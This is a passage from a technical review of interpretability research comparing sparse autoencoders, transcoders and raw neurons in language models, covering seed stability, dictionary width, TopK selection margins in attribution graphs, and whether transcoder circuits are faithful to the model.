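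The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many SAEs were trained.

Some of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Using only this description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy whether the latent was active in a passage. The latent's assigned partner in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would probably not have found the court-citation latent, and would have been wrong to conclude that the model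 has no such feature.

Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. It becomes more common when fewer latents are allowed to be active and when training runs longer, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiments both changes made seeds agree more. Paulo and Belrose suggest instead that the disagreement comes from the loss function's many local minima, and that the abrupt TopK rule may increase it.

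Gerasimov and colleagues used many more runs, training 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and they call these stable. The 10% that reappeared in at most 5% they call unstable.

The stable latents contribute more than the unstable ones to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. They are also active more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average against 0.18%, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by switching off four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly affected GPT-2's predictions when they fed the reconstruction back into the model. Removing stable latents did much more damage to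 both.

Unstable latents also tend to fire on spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones fire more often on phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. Claims about how a model represents spelling, as in the first-letter example, therefore involve the kind of latent that is least likely to reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed.

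As a null baseline, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable. Automatic explanations of these latents could still score highly, so a high score is poor evidence that a latent will reappear after retraining.

Individual unstable latents change with the seed, but they come from the same region in each run, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents occupy 59 to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, while those of an equally large set of stable latents occupy about 80%. The subspace that best fitted the unstable latents of one run also fitted those of other runs closely. A classifier that they trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well on another.

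That region is large, though. Even 59% of 768 dimensions is about 450, so knowing that a latent lies in it does little to narrow down its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic model is a simpler case, with 100 known features, 20 of which lie in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but as Gerasimov and colleagues say, it does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

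They also built a more stable dictionary from the repeated runs. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates and tuned the result on about 2 million tokens. This dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and its automatic explanations scored slightly higher (0.850 against 0.818). During tuning, some latents drifted towards directions with lower reappearance rates, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

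### Stability depends on the sparsity rule

The type of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
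| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The L1 dictionary is by far the most stable, but it needs nearly three times as many active latents as the smallest TopK dictionary to reach about the same accuracy. Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 training produced more overlap, and note that earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU SAEs reported over 90% overlap.

The L1 penalty breaks ties that a TopK rule leaves open, and in the "snake" example it favoured the absorbed dictionary. L1 runs may therefore produce similar dictionaries that share the same error, so their similarity does not show that L1 dictionaries are closer to the truth.

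Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

### Why 30% and 75% do not conflict

The two figures can be compared because both estimate the share of latents that reappear in one new run, but the SAEs behind them differ in almost every way. The 30% comes from 131,000 latents on an MLP of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the 75% from 16,384 latents on the residual stream of a much smaller model. Both teams used a threshold of 0.7, but Paulo and Belrose applied it to the encoder as well as the decoder and required a latent to have the same match in both.

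The closest available comparison uses Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents. Gerasimov and colleagues, using a version of the model trained on deduplicated text, found that 57% of the latents at layer 7 were stable, meaning that each returned in at least 95% of runs. The mean reappearance rate must therefore be at least 54%, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 42% at the same width. Matching the width and nearly matching the model thus removes much of the gap, but not all. The encoder condition could account for some of the rest, as could the location, since one team studied an MLP's output and the other the residual stream. The difference between Hungarian and best-match pairing probably contributes very little.

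The effect of width varies by model and layer. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M, wider SAEs agreed less with one another. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the width from 16,384 to 65,536 raised the share of unstable features at layer 7 of Pythia-160M from 6% to 47%, but reduced it at layer 4 of GPT-2 from 22% to 9%. A reappearance rate therefore applies only to the model, layer and settings for which it was measured, and researchers can't use a published rate as evidence that a new dictionary is stable.

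### A different number of latents

A dictionary that stays stable when retrained with a new seed may still change when it is made larger. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs find what the paper calls canonical units, a set that is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones).

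Researchers can test whether a smaller SAE is complete by stitching, which means moving latents from a larger SAE into it. They add one latent's contribution to the smaller SAE's output and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice, so researchers can instead replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE with the new one.

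Leask and colleagues applied this to eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used decoder similarity as a guide. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve it when added, and those above 0.7 tended to make it worse. They used a threshold of 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so the threshold needs adjusting from one set of dictionaries to another. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of latent, so the smaller ones had missed some information altogether, not just described it more coarsely.

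Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one is active for a blue square. The nine latents do better on the sparsity objective, even though colour and shape vary independently.

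One way to look for latents that combine several concepts is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. In one experiment, a meta-SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts a meta-SAE found often resembled latents from a smaller SAE.

This result is harder to interpret than the stitching result. A meta-SAE is another sparse dictionary with its own size and sparsity setting, so its pieces are no more certain to be basic than the latents it divides. The "Einstein" direction may contain a "scientist" component, but later layers could still use that direction as a single unit, and only an intervention could test whether they do. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

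Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, because their theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common latents of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They tested it on Gemini text embeddings, changing the seed, the sparsity and the width. The table gives the share of latents in each dictionary that had a match with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7:

| Latents | After a new seed | After raising the number active to 128 | In every larger dictionary |
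|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% |

The last column needs care because the smallest dictionary had to match eight larger ones, while the largest had to match only two. The original dictionaries allowed 32 active latents, except the largest, which allowed 64. At every width, changing this number altered more latents than changing the seed did. A researcher who retrains with new seeds but always uses the same sparsity setting will therefore underestimate how much the latents depend on the instrument.

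Paulo and Belrose conclude from their own experiments that SAEs seem to "diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". In the Gemini dictionaries, the number of matched latents rises with width, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, but the number of unmatched latents grows faster, so the matched share falls. Most of the latents that don't reproduce are probably rare, since Peng and colleagues found that more common latents were more likely to persist, though this was less clear in the smallest dictionaries.

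Changing the training text is a harsher test. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, and 26 to 59% of latents matched between dictionaries. For principal components, the directions along which data varies most, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Similarities between the texts are therefore unlikely to be the only reason the dictionaries overlap.

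Matching latents by direction can also overstate how many of them recur in another dictionary. When Peng and colleagues instead required matching latents to be active on the same inputs (a correlation of at least 0.7), the share of the 4,096 Gemini latents with a match in every larger dictionary fell from 72.6% to 59.7%. On a second embedding model, Nemotron, the share fell only from 69.4% to 66.4%.

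Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs contain more combinations, while Peng and colleagues expect combinations to break up into basic units as width grows. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionaries, the typical similarity between latents for different word beginnings under "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, which is consistent with the loss of a shared component. The training objective may explain much of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, whose L1 penalty does not limit splitting. Peng and colleagues used TopK and allowed more active latents as the dictionary grew, which reduces the pressure to combine. The text embeddings Peng and colleagues studied may also behave differently from GPT-2's residual stream.

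### How a small change switches latents on and off

Attribution graphs use latents as nodes, so they inherit these problems. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) traces a further problem, specific to these graphs, to the rule that determines which latents are active.

In a TopK SAE, only the latents with the $k$ largest encoder scores are active. A latent's margin is the distance between its score and the point at which its status would change. If all the relevant scores are positive and $\theta_k$ is the $k$th largest, the margin of a latent with score $p_j$ is

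$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \theta_{k+1} & \text{if latent } j \text{ is active} \\ p_j - \theta_k & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring latents out of three, P, Q and R. Their scores are 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0, so P and Q are active. P has a margin of 3.0, while the margins of Q and R are only 0.1 and −0.1. A researcher then switches off a latent in the layer below, which lowers the scores of P and Q by 0.1 and raises R's by 0.1.

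| Latent | Score before | Coefficient before | Score after | Coefficient after | Prediction with the old selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Q | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| R | 2.0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |

No score moved by more than 0.1, but two coefficients moved by 2.1. An ordinary attribution graph misses this because it predicts the score changes from derivatives and applies them only to the latents that were already active. It therefore predicts that Q falls slightly and R stays at zero. Its error is 0.98 times the size of the true change in the coefficients, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

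Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to every score, including those of inactive latents, and then picks the top $k$ again. In the example, it gives exactly the right coefficients. Li proves that it always does so when the model's computation between the two layers is linear along the intervention.

Such switches are common in real SAEs. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs for successive layers of small Pythia models, turning off one latent changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. The latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in coefficients. On a pair for Pythia-70M, redoing the selection reduced the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121. In a ReLU SAE, where coefficients grow smoothly from zero, the latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. JumpReLU also has thresholds,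 so graphs from JumpReLU dictionaries could have similar jumps, but Li measured only TopK and ReLU.

The margin graph predicted the coefficients more accurately than the ordinary graph, but its coefficients gave worse predictions of the model's behavior on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to prefer the verb form that fits the subject. Li wrote each graph's predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the change that the real intervention caused. Over 4,893 interventions, the mean error was 0.146 logits for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. The margin graph's error was also larger than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

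The three-latent example helps explain this. If the decoder directions of Q and R are perpendicular, replacing Q with R moves the SAE's reconstruction by about 3.0 ($2.1 \times \sqrt 2$), even if the activation itself hardly moves. The reconstruction error shifts in the opposite direction and cancels most of this jump. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so it added the jump to the activation without the shift that cancels most of it. In the public TopK SAEs, the decoded contribution of the latents that entered or left was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's activation.

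The margin graph therefore predicts the SAE's behaviour well, and much of that behaviour is an artifact of the cutoff. The output test covered one task and one pair of SAEs, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Li found a related problem when following an effect through two layers. Predictions that passed through decoded coefficients in the middle layer had a relative error of 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. A prediction that stayed in the residual stream until the last layer had an error of 0.053.

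### Carrying a graph from one seed to another

Li also measured how much of an attribution graph survives a new seed, using six pairs of TopK SAEs trained from different seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 32 of them active at a time. The full graph for dictionary pair $A$ is

$$W_A = E_A\, J\, D_A$$

where $D_A$ holds the decoder directions at the lower layer, $E_A$ the encoder directions at the upper layer, and $J$ describes how a small change at the lower layer affects the upper one. $J$ belongs to the model and is the same for every seed.

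Now suppose that each direction in $A$ is a weighted sum of a few directions in another pair, $B$, so that $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$. Substituting gives

$$W_A = N E_B\, J\, D_B M = N\, W_B\, M.$$

If these sparse maps $M$ and $N$ were exact, a researcher could compute one seed's graph from the other's without matching individual latents. Li fitted the maps with up to 32 directions per latent and scored the result by the share of the graph's squared norm that it reproduced. Li also ran this comparison on two pairs of SAEs, where the SAEs in each pair had the same initial weights but were trained on the data in a different order.

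| Comparison | Different seeds | Same seed, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, one-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph, sparse maps | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| $A$'s active latents, using all latents of $B$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| $A$'s active latents, using only the active latents of $B$ | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Matching each latent to a single partner works poorly, even when latents can share partners. When Li allowed sharing, the score between seeds rose only to 0.25. Most latents in one dictionary have no single equivalent in the other, and only 20% of the decoder directions had a good fit with one partner. Comparing two graphs node by node therefore makes them look more different than they are. Allowing 32 directions for each latent gives the fit a lot of freedom, but random maps with the same number of directions scored lower on every pair.

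The data-order column also shows that the usual seed test misses a source of variation. Paulo and Belrose changed only the initial weights and kept the order of the training data fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Li's experiment, changing only the order disrupted the graph nearly as much as changing the seed did.

The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 comes from the activity cutoff. Published graphs normally show only active latents. When Li restricted $B$'s graph in this way, it lost the inactive latents needed to express what was active in $A$. Most of these were just below the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of $B$'s inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%.

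In these SAEs, a tenth of the inactive latents is more than 1,600 per token, compared with 32 active ones, so the repaired graph would be far too large to read. When a node appears under one seed but not another, an easier check is to look up the scores of the most similar latents in the second dictionary. If those scores fall just short of the cutoff, the node's absence is very weak evidence about the model.

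## Autoencoders, transcoders and raw neurons compared

Comparisons across seeds and widths keep the training target fixed. At an MLP layer, researchers can also change the target by training a transcoder instead of an SAE, or use the MLP's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary.

### Imitating a computation

Dunefsky and colleagues turned to transcoders because an SAE latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace how one latent produces another. A transcoder makes the tracing simple, but it can also go wrong in a new way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that an SAE with understandable latents and accurate reconstructions is a valid account of what an activation contains, although absorption makes this claim a little too strong. A transcoder, however, can predict the right output by a mechanism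 that the layer doesn't use, much as two different sorting algorithms can return the same list.

Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input, $y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these units almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input $p$, with a 1 in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder gained a latent that detects $p$ and writes $p$:

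$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The latents for the three separate positions shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$. The layer itself processes $p$ like any other input. As with absorption, the sparsity objective favours one active latent over three.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the new latent's output on $p$ is exactly right. If the first entry of $p$ drops to 0.8, the layer's first three outputs are (0.8, 1, 1), but this latent alone gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The error is visible in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. At $p$, the layer's Jacobian for these three positions is the identity matrix, while the latent's is a matrix of ones. Flattened into vectors, the two matrices have a cosine similarity of $3/(\sqrt3 \cdot 3)$, or 0.58, even though the outputs at $p$ are identical.

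Penalizing the difference between the two Jacobians removed the spurious latent in this toy model. Olah doesn't recommend matching them perfectly in real models, because superposition blurs the Jacobian. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian should have one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are not worth modelling.

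In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, so it cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same outputs in every test. Intervening on the original model helps to distinguish them. In Anthropic's 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing the "Texas" latent with a "California" one made the model answer "Sacramento". But the edited direction still came from the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld consider the problem reduced but not removed.

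### Why the rankings conflict

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders on the same MLP layers with the same data. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds an ordinary linear map from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Their detection score measures how well a language model can tell from a latent's automatic explanation which passages activate it. To score fidelity, Paulo and colleagues put each dictionary's output into the original model and measured how much its prediction loss rose. These are the results for Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents:

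| Measure | Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Detection score | 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Added loss | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Added loss | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |

The plain transcoder is easier to explain than the SAE but degrades the model's predictions more. The skip transcoder does better than the SAE on both measures, and it also beat SAEs on Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Skip transcoders and SAEs were about equal on sparse probing and absorption.

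Earlier comparisons had ranked the plain transcoder higher on fidelity. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that researchers preferred transcoders to SAEs partly because transcoders disturbed the model's predictions less at a similar reconstruction error. The sparsity rule may explain some of the conflict, since Paulo and colleagues used TopK and earlier transcoders used an L1 penalty. Paulo and colleagues' transcoder figures also look noisy, because doubling the number of active latents raised the added loss from 1.23 to 1.46 when it should have lowered it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that the transcoder won on every metric in an artificial model with known features.

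Despite its advantage, the skip transcoder leaves part of the computation uninterpreted, because whatever passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no latent. Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of that part to future work. A high detection score also doesn't show that a latent reflects something the model learned, since Gerasimov and colleagues found high scores for latents from a GPT-2 with random weights.

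### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons come with the network, so they have no training seed and no reconstruction error. Most researchers nevertheless considered them too polysemantic for tracing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge that belief with Llama 3.1 8B and a subject–verb agreement task. They rank units by estimated influence, keep the top ones as a circuit $C$ and set all others to their average values. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, the circuit's faithfulness is

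$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ a model with every unit averaged out. A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full effect.

Two choices in earlier work had made neurons look worse than SAEs. The first was to use the entries of the MLP's output vector, which mix many neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before the final matrix multiplication instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A smaller gap to SAEs remained until Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated influence. They replaced integrated gradients, which averages derivatives over steps between two inputs, with RelP, which takes one derivative through a linearised copy of the model. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness. The poor results for neurons were therefore partly an artifact of the instrument.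 The comparison did not include transcoders.

Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups matching those in the Claude study, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Choosing neurons by their descriptions makes such a match more likely. The interventions are better evidence, because scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way.

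### Transcoder latents that match a neuron

If neurons can do this much, a transcoder may partly be relearning them. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski needed an input direction for each neuron. Current models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is a product, $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, with $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$. When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, and

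$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

If $u$ and $g$ have similar sizes, this points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ for positive $u$ and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ for negative $u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

They define a "neuron feature" as a latent whose encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 (0.6 in some tests) with those of the same neuron. Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire often. At the 0.6 threshold, they made up 8.9% of the latents and 63.8% of the activations in a public transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B. For the 27B model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. At the 0.7 threshold, their share of activations in the later half of the layers ranged from 14% to 59% across 13 public transcoders,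 and it was usually lower in the earlier half.

To see whether the other latents reflect the MLP's computation, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = W_{\text{down}}\left[\text{diag}(\sigma'(g) \odot u)\,W_{\text{gate}} + \text{diag}(\sigma(g))\,W_{\text{up}}\right], \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\mathsf T},$$

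$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},\, J_{\text{TC}}\rangle_F}{\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert_F\, \lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F}.$$

Here $d_f$ and $e_f$ are latent $f$'s decoder and encoder directions, and the last line is the same matrix cosine as in the absolute-value example. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron-matched latents alone, and about 0.05 for the other latents. Across six public transcoders, the unmatched latents reached around 0.1 in most layers. Keeping only the most active neurons gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's in late layers.

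The test somewhat favours neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron and a matched latent reproduces one of those terms. But by Olah's argument, a latent that captured a feature spread over ten neurons should match the one large component, so the low figure still counts against the unmatched latents as a group. However, the test covers only very small changes to the input, so a latent could have the wrong slope and still predict what happens when a feature disappears altogether.

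### New seeds and starting points

Shabalin and Piotrowski also retrained TopK transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with a new seed. They counted a latent as recurring if both its encoder and decoder had a close match in the other run. The percentages below are calculated from their rounded counts.

| Latents in dictionary | Recurring latents | Share of these that match a neuron | Neuron-matched latents that recur | Other latents that recur |
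|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 66,000 | 13,000 | 74% | 94% | 6% |
| 131,000 | 16,500 | 67% | 94% | 5% |
| 262,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

Latents that match a neuron almost always recur, while other latents rarely do. Making the dictionary 32 times wider only about doubled the number of recurring latents, to roughly 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer when each neuron's positive and negative signs are counted separately.

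JumpReLU transcoders behave very differently. Of 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 matched a neuron, so more than 50,000 recurred without a match. This conflicts with the paper's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these latents but do not explain them. The latents matter because the public Gemma transcoders, which the Jacobian results came from, also use JumpReLU.

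The unmatched latents in TopK transcoders also tended to stay near their random starting directions. After training, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and its starting value was 0.48 for unmatched latents and near zero for matched ones. In a JumpReLU transcoder with a similar starting scale, most latents that fired had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

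Another experiment initialized the encoders at neuron directions, which raised the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. In a comparison with 32 active latents, the fraction of unexplained variance increased only from 0.195 to 0.209. The training objective therefore hardly determines the encoder directions, and the share of latents that match a neuron depends on the training recipe as well as the model.

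### Accurate outputs and accurate predictions

Not every error in a transcoder's output affects the model's next-token predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the output error as the fraction of variance unexplained, and the effect on predictions as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the transcoder.

On Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons at first gave an unexplained fraction above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map to correct the pruned output. This brought the neurons' KL divergence below that of the transcoders, both on Gemma and on other models, although the neurons still reconstructed the output much less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on behaviour.

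The comparison was not quite even, because the linear map's training directly penalized KL divergence and the transcoders did not get the same correction. In attribution graphs, which use a different measure of completeness, the public Gemma transcoders did better than neurons at the usual graph sizes. When Shabalin and Piotrowski examined only the strongest activations, neurons looked about as easy to interpret as latents, but they looked clearly harder to interpret across the whole range of activations.

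### Line breaks, addition, "red" and word pairs

Anthropic researchers found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire at particular character positions in a line and help the model predict line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar latents in Gemma 3 4B, using *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped to fixed widths. At layer 20, seven of the eight clearest latents tracked the response of a single neuron, and most of these also matched it in their weights. Matches were less common with a looser filter over all layers, where only 27 of 142 position latents matched a neuron.

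For addition, Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced much of Llama 3.1 8B's ability to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a public transcoder that write to the same output subspace:

| Removed from the MLP's output | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 latents closest to these neurons | 75.2% |
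| The other 24 latents | no noticeable change |

They conclude that the 24 latents are artifacts of incomplete training. Their figures make that doubtful, because removing the 24 along with the 63 lowers accuracy by a further 45 points. Perhaps the two groups write overlapping parts of the answer, so that removing the smaller group lowers accuracy only when the larger one is also removed. Only 10 of the 24 fire on addition prompts, so a few latents may account for most of the further drop.

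In the third case, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on that word, but none is specific to red. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder has latents whose strongest examples contain only "red". One latent's decoder is close to a sum of four neurons' directions:

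$$d \approx 0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. In the graph from the public Gemma transcoder on the same prompt, the only latents related to these neurons were neuron-matched, and some were as polysemantic as the neurons. Two transcoders of the same layer can therefore divide the same information into different units.

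Transcoders did best on bigrams, pairs of adjacent words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 bigrams in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, using negative examples that contained only one word of the pair. They report a mean AUC (the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.988 for neurons, but their detailed results show that a probe needs eight neurons to reach it. A single neuron reached only 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for a single latent.

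They then looked up the text on which each selected unit fires most strongly. That text contained the target bigram for 75.6% of the latents and 0.0% of the neurons. A neuron can respond mainly to something else and also fire weakly on "social security", which is enough for a probe to detect the bigram. The probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that any one neuron stands for the bigram.

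A transcoder may give a bigram its own latent even if the model has no such unit. Common word pairs recur constantly in training text, and repetition under sparsity pressure produced the spurious latent in Olah's toy model. The result also depends on the dictionary. On Qwen 3 4B, two transcoders had similar AUCs, but the strongest example contained the bigram for 21.7% of latents in one and 2.6% in the other. The one with the higher share was a Matryoshka transcoder, in which smaller subsets of the latents must also reconstruct the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents bigrams in this way.

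Most of their tests used dense base models, English text and single-layer transcoders, and the seed comparison covers one layer of one model. Jacobian alignment doesn't measure the effects of larger interventions. All their interpretability scores are automatic.

### Cross-layer transcoders can skip a step

Because its latents also write to later layers, a cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the model's own steps than a single-layer one. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show what can go wrong in a small network that they built by hand to compute

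$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

from inputs of $+1$ or $-1$. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer compute parts of the two XORs, for example $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, which is 1 only if $a=1$ and $b=-1$. One neuron in the second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is positive only when both XORs are true.

The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly with no active latents in the second. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Removing the second-layer neuron from the real network destroys the answer, but the transcoder's circuit has no active latent there to remove. The two circuits predict different results for that intervention, so the lookup table is an artifact rather than an equivalent description. Transcoders trained on each layer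 separately did recover the second step.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. In the common version, it grows with the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's output directions. A latent that writes with equal strength to four layers is therefore penalized only twice as much as one that writes to a single layer ($\sqrt4 = 2$), while four separate latents would be penalized four times as much. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer separately. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were spread over the layers.

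The toy network might exaggerate the problem, because a lookup table for only 16 inputs is small, but real models show a similar pattern. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained together had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that, in two public cross-layer transcoders, the latents that wrote most to later layers were the least similar to neurons.

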